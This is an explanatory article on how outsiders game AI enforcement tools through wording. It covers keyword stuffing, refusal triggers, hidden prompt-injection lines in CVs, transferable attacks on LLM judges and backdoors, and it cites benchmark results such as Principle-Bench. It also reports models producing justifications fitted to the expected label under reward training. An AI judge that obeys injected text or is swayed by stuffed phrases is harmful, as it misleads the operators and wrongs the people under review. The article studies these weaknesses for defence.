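# How trigger words and phrasing can manipulate AI enforcement tools without access to the model

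## What these tools read and who writes it

An enforcement tool is software that helps an organisation decide whether someone has broken a rule, or whom to investigate, block, refuse or defund. Platforms use these tools on posts, employers on job applications, security teams on program code, and government agencies on tips from the public and requests for money. Many newer tools contain a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which can answer plain-language questions about a document.

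Much of the text that goes into these tools comes from people with a stake in the result. A seller writes the listing that a marketplace checks for banned claims, an applicant writes the CV, and an informant writes the tip. These writers can't inspect the model or change its settings, but they choose the words it receives. Manipulating an enforcement tool means choosing those words for their effect on the tool rather than for what they tell a reader. A trigger term is a word or phrase that shifts the tool's output more than its meaning in context warrants. Keyword stuffing means adding approved-sounding phrases to a text while leaving the conduct it describes unchanged.

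Manipulation under this definition is not necessarily wrong. The organiser of a breast cancer support group who avoids a word that a crude filter treats as obscene is manipulating the filter, but few people would blame her. Some edits made with the tool in mind are not manipulation at all. An applicant who learns that reviewers want a risk assessment, and adds one she actually carried out, has told the reader something true and relevant.

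### One listing, from form to decision

In a hypothetical but typical case, an online marketplace bans claims that a food cures disease, and a seller then submits a listing for a herbal tea.

A seller fills in a form with a product name, a description and a shop name, and attaches a leaflet as a PDF. She supplies all of this text, including the parts that look like background. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Meta, includes an example prompt that gives the model a post along with the account's name, self-description, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The user supplies nearly all of that. A program then extracts plain text from the seller's leaflet. This usually removes type size and colour, so white lettering on a white page, which no shopper would see, reaches the next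 stage looking just like the headline.

The next stage is a keyword filter, because matching words costs far less than running a large model. *Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live?* (2026), a measurement of exaggerated language in influencers' posts, used word rules to choose which posts an LLM would label. The rules found nothing in 86% of posts, so those posts never reached the LLM. This was a research project and didn't affect anyone's account, but a marketplace that built its checks the same way would apply its most capable component, the LLM, only to sellers who had used a listed word.

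If the tea listing gets further, it goes to a classifier or an LLM judge. A classifier is a program that assigns an input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "allowed" or "violation". An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to give a verdict or score. Large platforms often use both. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes small, fast models handling most posts while LLMs take the grey-area cases, such as sarcasm or complicated harassment.

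These tools may output a score, a label with a short reason, or a summary for a human reviewer. Summaries deserve some suspicion because the complainant's wording helps shape them, and a reviewer who reads only the summary of a long complaint won't see that wording or anything odd in it.

The operator chooses the threshold at which a score has a consequence. A low threshold produces more false positives (innocent items flagged) and a high one more false negatives (violations missed). Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a common arrangement, in which the system may remove a post if it rates a violation as nearly certain and sends less certain cases to people. Software then performs triage, sorting the waiting cases by urgency or suspicion so that limited staff see some first. Meta (2024) says it ranks content by how severe the potential harm is, how fast the content is spreading,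 and how likely it is to break the rules. An author's wording can plausibly affect the estimates of severity and likelihood. Some operators add another program to decide which verdicts need a human check. Bachar, Levi and Ben-Porat (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained one on signals from the LLM's own output, including the probabilities it gave to its words, so that only risky cases go to a person.

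At the end someone, or something, acts: the listing appears, disappears, or stays up while an investigator opens a file.

A tool's high confidence can also keep a case from human review. In 2025 Meta said it was using LLMs to screen some posts that it was "highly confident" broke no rules, which freed reviewers for likelier violations, according to a report carried by the radio station WYSU (2025). A manipulator therefore benefits more from text that the tool passes with high confidence, since a person may still review text that barely passes.

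heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that LLMs had already replaced half of the company's human review requests, and that the share was to reach 90 percent for certain content types by the end of the year. How well the systems work is disputed. Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) relays complaints from Meta employees to the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that they should leave up. Meta answered that its latest systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10 percent more violations. Both sides could be right, and an average over posts in general reveals little about the small share written with the AI moderator in mind.

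### Three ways to reach a verdict

A word list is the easiest of these tools to understand. The program checks whether the text contains any string on the list. It flags "this tea does not cure anything" if "cure" is on the list, and passes "say goodbye to diabetes" if nobody added that phrase. Operators like word lists because they are cheap and anyone can see why an item matched. US agencies have used them to screen grants.

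A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead of following a written list. Its developers collect thousands of examples, people label them, and a learning procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers agree with the labels as often as possible. In the simplest kind, each word has one weight, and the program adds up the weights of the words present and compares the total with a cut-off. Later kinds, such as those built on Google's 2018 language model BERT, also take account of the surrounding words. Kath and colleagues rate these models as good at detecting explicit slurs but weak on sarcasm and coded language. They also describe errors that arise when certain words happen to coincide with certain labels. Toxicity classifiers commonly flag harmless statements that mention minority groups and miss hostile ones phrased politely. The classifier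 has learned which words tend to accompany abuse in its examples, but the presence of those words doesn't prove that a new post is abusive.

With an LLM judge, the operator writes the rule out in ordinary language. Liu and colleagues set out the procedure formally. The system joins three pieces of text into one input, *q*: an instruction *I*, the policy *P* and the content under review *C*. The model then produces a chain of reasoning, a label, and a probability that the content violates the policy. The system records a violation when

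P(violation | *q*) ≥ τ,

where τ is the threshold, which the operator tunes on a set of cases with known answers. The seller controls *C* and nothing else. But *C* sits in the same input as the instruction and the policy, and the probability depends on the whole of it.

In practice, the probability is often less graded than the formula suggests. Liu and colleagues found that scores from their reasoning models bunched near zero and one, because the written reasoning has usually determined the label by the time the model gives it. To counter this, they tried sampling several chains of reasoning and averaging the results. They also found that when they rewarded a model only for correct final labels, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and that models increasingly produced justifications fitted to the expected label. They changed the rewards to counter this, but the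 finding is still a reason to be cautious about treating a judge's stated reasons as a record of which words influenced its label.

Prompts vary a good deal. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, gave six models a comment along with the forum's name, description and rules. It tried eleven prompt templates and used a small program to reduce each answer to "approve" or "remove" plus the number of the broken rule. *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a filter that blocks recommended content according to a user's own rules. Its judge prompt tells the model to rely only on the actual text and visible image features and not to infer hidden intent. This is a sensible guard against overreach, but it also makes the content author's choice of words close to decisive.

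The same work compared a keyword filter with an LLM that read only the text. In one test set, 39 of 266 items should have been blocked. The keyword filter caught 6 of them and wrongly blocked 26 others, while the LLM caught 32 and wrongly blocked 109. Both were baselines for a system that the researchers expected to do better, so neither had much tuning. Still, it is common for an LLM to recognise far more ways of saying something than a keyword filter does, and to raise more false alarms.

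A well-tuned judge does much better on ordinary material. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) reports that an LLM labeller came within about 3.2% of human agents' accuracy on test cases whose answers subject experts had checked. It is unclear how well such a labeller performs when the author is trying to defeat it. LLMs still rely on surface cues to some extent. Kath and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jaremko in which the same model could rate a veiled insult as harmful under one prompt and neutral under another. Models in that study also flagged harmless mentions of sensitive groups while missing euphemisms. Kath and colleagues add that asking a model to reason before it answers gives some protection against mere keyword matching.

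### What the writer may want

People who write for the tool do not all want the same thing. The marketplace can supply an invented example of each aim.

- To get one's own text passed: the tea seller drops the word "cures" and writes of "traditional support for healthy blood sugar", while telling customers on the phone what she told them before.
- To get someone else flagged: a rival reports her perfectly safe tea in the vocabulary of poisoning and child endangerment.
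- To obtain no verdict at all: she adds a paragraph on a forbidden subject to the leaflet, hoping that the model will decline to process the document.
- To swamp the queue: a competitor files two thousand reports about two thousand shops, each worded as an emergency, so that reviewers reach the true ones late.

The rival's tactic could also be used on an immigration tip line, against a person instead of the tea. The paragraph in the leaflet is a refusal trigger, which is text on a forbidden subject inserted so that a safety-trained model declines to analyse the rest. Some malware carries comments written for AI scanners. Refusal triggers depend on a conflict that Kath and colleagues note between the safety filters of general-purpose models and the neutrality a classifier needs, since a moderator has to look at the material a chatbot has learned to avoid. A refusal helps the seller if the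 pipeline lets unprocessed items through by default, but it draws attention to her if the pipeline sends them to a person.

Security researchers sort attacks by what they damage. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines an integrity violation as an attacker making a system produce the wrong output, and an availability breakdown as an attacker keeping others from getting timely and reliable use of it. A false pass and a false accusation are integrity violations. Flooding the queue is an attack on availability, even though it uses up the reviewers' time and the software may be working perfectly. A refusal has elements of both, because the service fails, but only for the one document that its author wanted nobody to examine.

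### What the writer can see

What an attacker can calculate depends heavily on how much they know about the model. An attacker with the most access has the model's weights and can compute which small changes to an input would change the output most. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack "white-box" when the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, "black-box" when the attacker knows little or nothing about how it works inside, and "gray-box" when the attacker's knowledge falls in between.

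Black-box attackers may still have query access, meaning they can submit trial inputs to the target system and see its outputs. An attacker can change a text slightly, check the score, keep the changes that helped and repeat. Some methods work even when the system returns only a final label, and Vassilev and colleagues say recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

Most people who face an enforcement tool have less than that. They can submit text and read public material such as the rules, the vendor's brochure, news reports and court filings. They may also be able to download a similar model and practise on it, hoping that inputs that mislead it will also mislead the target, a tendency called transfer. A manipulation prepared without testing it on the target system is a no-query attack. Vassilev and colleagues use a related term for LLM systems, "resource control", to mean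 the power to alter documents that the model will take in. By that definition, an applicant has resource control over her own application.

In practice, query access is a matter of degree. Someone who can spend an afternoon rewriting and reposting a blocked post has query access, because each attempt shows whether the new wording passes. A grant applicant who receives a single decision after five months, without reasons, has almost none. The same model could therefore be much easier to probe when it screens posts than when it screens grant applications.

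Real attackers do not always use mathematical optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case study by Apruzzese and others of a commercial detector for phishing pages, the fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 that someone had altered to evade it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of optimisation. The sample left out pages that the detector had passed with confidence, so it cannot show how often the tricks worked, and the tricks involved images rather than words. Still, the case suggests that studying only the most sophisticated attacks would miss a good part of what attackers do.

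### Neighbouring attacks

Several better-known attacks on AI look similar but work differently. To plant a backdoor, someone tampers with the model before its owner puts it to use. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes backdoors that stay dormant through normal testing and activate when a particular trigger appears. One common way to plant them is data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or alters examples in the training data. Both attacks change the model, whereas the tea seller leaves it unaltered.

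The two subjects do overlap, though. The same programme found that models often acquire "natural" Trojans, which are shortcuts learned unintentionally from training data, such as linking cows with grass. An outsider may be able to exploit a natural Trojan much as an attacker exploits a planted one, and a trigger term in an enforcement tool can be a natural Trojan. Wording can also affect training, though slowly. Meta uses its reviewers' decisions to train its technology, so a text that deceives the reviewers could later teach the tool something false.

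Jailbreaking means prompting a chatbot to produce output that its developer meant to prevent. The jailbreaker is the chatbot's user and wants the output for himself. The user of an enforcement tool is the agency or platform. Someone who writes text to manipulate the tool never converses with the model, and wants it to give that user a wrong answer.

Prompt injection comes closest to this subject and overlaps with it. It is text inside the material under review that the model treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate with no direct access to the system hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. This can work because an LLM receives instructions and evidence as a single run of text, from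 which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). David C thinks there may never be a complete fix.

Injection, however, works only on tools that follow instructions. Word lists and simple trained classifiers don't, but a well-chosen word can still change their output. Persuasive wording can also influence an LLM without giving it an instruction, as when the tea seller writes "traditional support for healthy blood sugar". A perfect barrier between instructions and data would stop the candidate's hidden line but not the tea seller's sentence, because the marketplace uses the tool to evaluate that sentence.

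## Theory: why access to the model is not needed

The herbal tea seller never sees the marketplace's model. Her hope that a reworded listing will pass depends on four claims, none of which is about the model's weights or code.

- The verdict depends on the text. This fails where the operator decides on other grounds, such as a laboratory test of the tea or a look at the payment records. Where the text is one input among several, wording can tip only the cases that the other evidence leaves close.
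- The person under review controls the text. This fails where the words come from someone with no stake in the result. It also fails where a form has only tick boxes, which leave her free to lie but not to choose her words.
- Some features of the text move the verdict while the conduct behind it stays the same. This would fail for a tool that gave every paraphrase of the same claim the same verdict.
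- An outsider can guess or learn which features those are. This fails if the tool's quirks are peculiar to it, or if they change faster than news of them spreads.

If all four hold for a tool, an outsider can change its verdict without changing what she does. Few people would dispute that a document-screening tool depends on documents, or that applicants write their own applications. The harder questions are whether wording alone changes verdicts, and whether outsiders can find out which wording does.

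### A filter made of word weights

Researchers first studied both questions closely in email spam. A classifier of the simplest kind might add up word weights and block any message with a total above 0. A message selling pills scores +3.0. The sender adds four ordinary words common in office email, each worth −0.9. The total falls to −0.6, so the message passes with its offer unchanged. Three words would have left the total at +0.3, and the message would still have been blocked.

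The weights come from counting. In a naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind in the early 2000s, the weight of a word is

log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ],

the logarithm of how much more often the word appears in spam than in legitimate mail. A weight of −0.9 belongs to a word about two and a half times as common in legitimate mail. The filter is "naive" because it treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. In the example, if the total includes the filter's starting estimate of how common spam is, the four words take the odds from 20 to 1 in favour of spam down to roughly 1 to 2. That would be reasonable if the sender had written them for some ordinary purpose. But the sender picked them for their weights, so they are no evidence of innocence at all.

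Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated filtering as a game. The sender looks for the edit that gets a spam message through with the least effort, and leaves the message alone if the edit would take more effort than delivery is worth. They tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Their ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. It missed all 481 when the sender could add up to 20 words to each, and 408 when the sender could only replace words with synonyms.

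They also built a filter that accounted for the sender's strategy. For each message, it worked out which spam messages a sender would have disguised to look like that one. It missed 93 messages in the word-adding test and 164 in the synonym test. When both sides kept adapting in the word-adding game, they never reached a stable outcome. The filter treated words that worked in one round as suspicious in the next, so the sender dropped them, and a round later they worked again.

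These numbers show how far wording alone can move a verdict, but not that an outsider could move it as far, because the simulated sender knew every weight in the filter. Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* (2005). In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), they measured what a sender could do with less knowledge of the filter. They trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled: naive Bayes, and a "maximum entropy" filter, which also adds up word weights but sets them by a different procedure. They then estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

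| What the sender could do | Words needed, naive Bayes (trial messages) | Words needed, maximum entropy (trial messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from public text | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Test words and keep the first that help | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Test words and keep the strongest | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The top row is a no-query attack. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because spammers had already stuffed their mail with random words. The most common English words helped only in large numbers, with 845 needed at best and over 2,000 at worst. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in a public archive of spam worked better. Reuters news articles supplied the best word list against naive Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy, where the sender would have needed 735 words instead of 149. A sender unable to send test messages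 would not have known which source to use.

The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam. But it was also easier to beat by testing, because a few of its words carried very large weights. So a tool's accuracy on ordinary text is a poor guide to how well it will catch text written to get past it. Lowd and Meek found only one effective remedy, which was frequent retraining. After they added attacked messages to the training data, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attacks.

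Large language models do not add up fixed weights, so these figures should not be applied to them. But wording still seems able to change their verdicts when the substance stays the same. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested LLM judges on flawed solutions, with and without persuasive language based on seven strategies that go back to Aristotle. The judges often gave the same flawed solution a higher score when it included persuasive language. Every judge in the study was susceptible, and combining several techniques worked better than using one. Keyword stuffing, which researchers have tried on AI compliance checkers, exploits the same weakness.

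### The price of a change

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, gave the general theory, which covers job applicants and borrowers as well as spammers. Their game has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury moves first and publishes a classifier *f*, which gives each input +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant starts with an input *x*, looks at *f*, and may change *x* to some other input *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Contestant's payoff is

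*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*),

the value of the verdict minus the cost of the change. Moving from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so a rejected Contestant makes the change if the cheapest accepted input costs less than 2, and otherwise stays put. Jury wants the verdict to match the truth about the original *x*, before any tampering.

In their opening example, studies have found that the number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school, so a school might be tempted to count books when it selects pupils. But books are cheap, and parents who learned of the rule could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The correlation in the old data was real, but it holds only while parents have no reason to buy books to improve their child's chances of admission.

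How much someone would lose by changing a feature therefore determines whether a classifier can safely use it. In an example from Hardt and colleagues, a spammer whose message links to malware can freely change most of the words, but removing the link defeats the message's purpose. Similarly, the tea seller can delete "cures" in a minute and lose nothing, but she might lose sales if she stopped telling customers by phone that the tea treats diabetes. A marketplace would like to base its verdict on the phone calls, but it has only the listing.

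In the extreme case, every rejected text has an accepted rewording at zero cost. The payoff then implies that every Contestant who knows the classifier is accepted, and the verdict gives no information about anyone's conduct.

For a broad class of cost functions, Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can do nearly as well as possible with a simple rule: score each input by how costly it is to reach, and set the threshold high enough to allow for gaming. Suppose admission to a school is worth 2 units to a family, and the school wants families whose books are worth more than 10. It should require 12, because a family that starts at 10 or below would have to spend at least as much as admission is worth. However, a deserving family with 11 units of books then has to buy one more, only because other families might game the rule. The rule also needs to measure something that is hard to change, and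 wording takes almost no effort to change.

A published rule can lead people to improve as well as to cheat. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) points out that the classical theory holds the true label fixed, so that any change counts as manipulation, and calls this assumption "often too restrictive". A seller who reads the marketplace's ban and stops making health claims, on the phone as well as in writing, deserves her new verdict. Her listing may be identical to that of a seller who changed only the listing, and no tool that reads only listings could then tell the two sellers apart.

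### What an outsider can learn

In the original game, Contestant knows the classifier exactly. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) highlights this assumption, which rarely holds for real people. They usually have only partial knowledge from several sources.

Published rules are the most obvious source of information for an outsider. A platform has to tell its users what it bans, and a regulator usually says what a compliant document should contain. From these rules, an outsider can learn which terms matter but not how much each one affects the decision. The tea seller can learn from the marketplace's policy that "cures" is risky, but she still has to guess about "supports".

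How much a leak reveals depends on the kind of tool. If the tool is a word list, the leaked list reveals the entire mechanism. If it is an LLM judge, a leaked prompt reveals the criteria but not how the model will apply them to a borderline phrase.

Applicants can also pool their texts and outcomes. A single refusal tells an applicant almost nothing, because any of several hundred words might have caused it, or none of them. With a thousand applicants, the pooled results are much like the labelled examples developers use to build classifiers. US researchers did a rough version of this when they pooled lists of words that seemed to get grants flagged. An applicant who uses such a list may never have tested anything, but the group has had a kind of query access to the model.

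However, shared outcomes are weaker evidence than deliberate tests. The simpler of Lowd and Meek's testing methods found 100 helpful words in under 1,000 trial messages in over 60% of runs, but each trial was designed to isolate the effect of a single word. Real applications differ in hundreds of ways at once, including quality, so a crowd of a thousand will sometimes blame a harmless word that happened to appear in several rejected texts. Many people will copy whoever succeeded instead of analysing the outcomes. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* models this behaviour and finds that the more people rely on imitation, the less they damage the classifier's accuracy.

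Finally, an outsider can rehearse on a similar system. The word counts in the spam study were a primitive form of this, using public text in place of the filter's private training data. Lowd and Meek note that a sender with the exact data and settings could have worked out the exact weights of the naive Bayes filter. Someone facing an LLM judge today can often find a closer substitute than public text, because the operator may have built the tool on a model that anyone can rent or download. The outsider then lacks only the operator's instructions and any extra training.

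Operators can withhold some of this. Hardt and colleagues doubted that secrecy would last, because information leaks and outsiders can often learn a classifier from its decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) assumes that people will keep trying to improve their results even when they don't know the rule. That seems a safe assumption, but it doesn't mean they will succeed.

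### From one model to another

Rehearsal is useful only if its results transfer to the target. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why this can happen even between models that look nothing alike inside. Take a network that computes *f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*), where φ turns the input into a list of internal numbers and *w* weights those numbers to give the output. Now build a second network that scrambles the internal numbers with an invertible matrix *Q* and adjusts the weights to compensate:

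(*Q*ᵀ*w*) · (*Q*⁻¹φ(*x*)) = *w* · φ(*x*).

The two networks give the same output for every input, so any altered input that fools one must fool the other. An outsider can alter only the text, but this kind of change can transfer. Direct changes to one network's internal numbers would not transfer, because the other network arranges its numbers differently.

Real models differ, but Gupta and colleagues argue that training on similar data makes them similar functions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the ordinary mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and measured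 the models' errors against human ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore not make rehearsal harder. But the study used honest inputs, and models that share mistakes on those might not share them on doctored ones.

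In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used four small public classifiers to prepare synonym swaps, then tried the swaps on other systems that had played no part in the preparation. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, the swaps changed the verdict of Google's commercial sentiment service for 75% of the reviews it had first classified correctly, and of Alibaba's for 64%. Rates were similar for three language models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, at between 64% and 73%. When these models sorted news articles by topic, the rates fell to between 32% and 42%.

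Those rates somewhat overstate how well an attacker would do in practice. Liu, Zhang and colleagues counted a success if any of ten candidate texts worked, and a person who can submit only once would do worse. They limited the edits with a numerical measure of distance between texts, which does not ensure that a human reader would find the meaning unchanged. The language models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Still, the experiment shows that someone can prepare useful edits without interacting with the target. Success also depended heavily on how the edits were prepared, and two earlier techniques had success rates below 20% against both commercial services.

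Some texts work on many models, so an outsider can use them without testing them first. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked LLM judges whether an answer matched a reference solution, and submitted answers containing only a blank space, a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. On one test set of general questions, Llama 3 70B accepted these empty answers 66% of the time on average and Qwen2.5 72B 51%. GPT-4o accepted 10%, while GPT-o1 and Claude 4 accepted under 1%. The same trick worked on models from different companies, but an outsider who didn't know which model the operator used could not have predicted whether it would work most of the time or almost never.

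Results on jailbreaks are just as uneven. Gupta and colleagues developed text attacks on two models at a time and tried them on 14 others. The success rate for a single attack ranged from 0 to 100%. Attacks seemed to transfer better between models built on the same language model. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found a similar pattern across 20 openly available models. The more alike two models were internally, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other.

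Other attacks transfer poorly between models. *ThinkTrap* (2025) describes prompts that push a model into producing extremely long answers. These prompts transferred poorly even within one model family and mostly failed on brand new models, though they did well between models fine-tuned on the same data. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues report on a large 2026 prompt injection competition. They found attack strategies that worked across several model families and in 21 of 41 scenarios, but they also released 95 attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen and failed against every closed model.

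These results suggest that rehearsing on a model closely related to the target is worthwhile, while rehearsing on an arbitrary model is unreliable. Shared training data seems to matter more than a shared brand. Plain, natural wording may also transfer between models better than text finely tuned to one model. The long-answer prompts are consistent with this, but none of these studies was designed to test it on enforcement tools.

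### Rules and evidence in one stream

An outsider can use prompt injection against an LLM judge, but not against a spam filter, because the policy and the document reach the LLM as a single run of text. SQL injection is a similar attack, in which someone types database commands into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how engineers fixed the structure of the command before inserting the user's text, so that the database could no longer read the text as a command. That works because SQL has a formal grammar, but nothing in English grammar marks a sentence as an order to the reader rather than part of the evidence. Developers also train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

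Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned this observation into a proof. A language model starts by converting each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The token "approve" gets the same vector whether the operator wrote it in the policy or an applicant wrote it in a CV. Suppose someone has to tell from such a vector alone whether it came from the trusted or the untrusted part, with each equally likely. The lowest achievable error rate is

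½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 if the two sources produce vectors with the same frequencies to 1 if they never produce the same vector. At a TV of 0.98, even a perfect guesser gets the source wrong once in a hundred times. The error reaches zero only if the two sources never overlap.

The rest of the proof connects this confusion to the model's decisions. Untrusted text feeds into the same internal calculation that produces refusals and authorisations, and no finite amount of training can cover the endless ways of encoding the same content. Pant and colleagues conclude that a model of this design cannot guarantee the same decision for two inputs with the same meaning. They apply the result mainly to disguised spellings and meaningless added strings, but it allows broader definitions of "same meaning". If two phrasings of one health claim count as equivalent,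 the result applies to the tea seller's rewording as well as to a hidden command.

The raw vectors for policies and CVs obviously overlap, because the two share a vocabulary. Deeper in the network, the internal numbers also reflect a token's position and context, which could in principle separate the two sources. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that some overlap remains there. The assumption is plausible given how many attacks succeed, and they say their main impossibility result does not depend on it.

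The proof also does not cover some designs, including models that encode trusted and untrusted text separately and systems in which ordinary software outside the model gives the final authorisation. This software can stop an injected command from deleting a file or closing a case. It helps less when its only information is the model's assessment of the document, as will often be the case in an enforcement tool.

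Separate channels look more promising. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) reports a test with two small models, each trained once in the usual way and once with the system's instructions, the user's input and the model's response in separate streams. The separated versions resisted injection better on nearly every benchmark without special security training, though they were not immune. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem and describes most current approaches as "best-effort heuristics".

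### What the theory leaves open

These theoretical results do not show how often manipulation succeeds. Even if no guarantee is possible, a tool might fail once in a million documents or every day.

The theory helps explain why people would try to manipulate a classifier they don't know. If an author's text will otherwise fail, a rewording that has a chance *p* of working is worth 2*p* − *c* to her on the scale that Hardt and colleagues use, where *c* is the cost of rewording. With a cost of 0.1, trying is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 5%. Low-cost manipulation could therefore be common even where it seldom works. But a bad guess can only hurt an author whose text would have passed, as the random dictionary words hurt the spammers, and she may not know whether hers would have. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) also cites recent evidence that real manipulation departs substantially from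 the rational behavior the model assumes.

Measured success rates don't settle the matter either, because they depend on what the experimenters allowed. In the prompt-injection competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation they were attacking and watch how the model responded. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on a model's vulnerability to a single-turn attack, not an estimate of how often attacks happen in the world. An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, someone who could make 200 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, while a grant applicant who submits one proposal a year would have a 0.5% chance each year.

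## Experiments on AI compliance checkers

A compliance checker is an enforcement tool that judges whether a document complies with a written rule. Software can easily check some rules, such as a requirement that every advertisement carry a risk warning. Broad principles such as fairness are harder to check, because an advertisement can contain every required disclaimer and still mislead. A list of phrases can't settle such cases, so developers use LLM judges. Strategic classification theory predicts that people will game these judges, because approved-sounding phrases take almost no effort to add. Researchers have recently tested the judges in two ways, by adding phrases to the text under review and by removing the rule.

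### The promotions in Principle-Bench

In *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, Sarkar (2026) released Principle-Bench, a set of 168 invented promotions for cryptoassets. They test two principles of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. One requires promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading". The other, the Consumer Duty, requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

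An openly available language model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the promotions. For each one, Sarkar gave the model a summary of public FCA material, some details of the product and audience, and the verdict that the promotion should deserve. That requested verdict then served as the correct answer. The promotions form four sets:

- 100 ordinary promotions.
- 30 paraphrases, which share at most five meaningful words with any of Sarkar's example phrases.
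- 28 stuffed promotions, each with at least three inserted phrases that point towards the wrong verdict. The substance is supposed to stay the same.
- 10 borderline promotions.

The example phrases are short statements typical of good or bad promotions. The LLM judge's prompt included all of them, and the stuffed phrases came from the same collection, so the simulated writer could in effect see part of the judge's instructions. A real promoter working from the FCA's public guidance would have to guess, and would probably do somewhat worse.

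Sarkar compared six methods. The simplest counts keywords. Three others (MiniLM, BGE and mxbai) turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and check whether it lies closer, on average, to the good examples or the bad ones. The fifth uses gpt-oss-120b itself as an LLM judge. The last, a cascade, runs the keyword counter first and uses the LLM judge only if the counter's score falls between 0.4 and 0.6. Sarkar used 20 of the ordinary promotions to tune the methods and tested them on the other 80.

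### What the added phrases did

The LLM judge did best on ordinary promotions, with 96% of its verdicts correct on the fairness principle and 74% on the Consumer Duty. The cascade followed at 94% and 67%. The keyword counter scored 52% and 54%, and all three embedding methods scored 50%, no better than chance. The judge and the cascade also handled paraphrases well.

On the stuffed Consumer Duty promotions, the judge's accuracy fell from 74% to 27%. That is well below chance, so the phrases usually pushed the judge to the wrong answer rather than just confusing it. Its accuracy stayed at 92% on the stuffed fairness promotions.

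Sarkar attributes the difference to the kind of phrase. The good examples for the Consumer Duty are short statements of fact, such as how much loss a customer can bear, and the judge gave credit to a bad promotion that contained them. The good examples for the fairness principle are general claims, such as that the promotion "presents a fair picture", which do little to make a text look fair. Sarkar calls this kind of keyword stuffing "compliance theatre".

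This account is plausible, and other work fits it. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an LLM found a company compliant with a data protection rule because the company had published details of its outsourcing. The LLM missed the rule's conditions about timing. But Sarkar did not test the explanation directly. The two principles differ in other ways, and the judge was already much weaker on the Consumer Duty before anyone inserted phrases. A direct test would insert both kinds of phrase under both principles.

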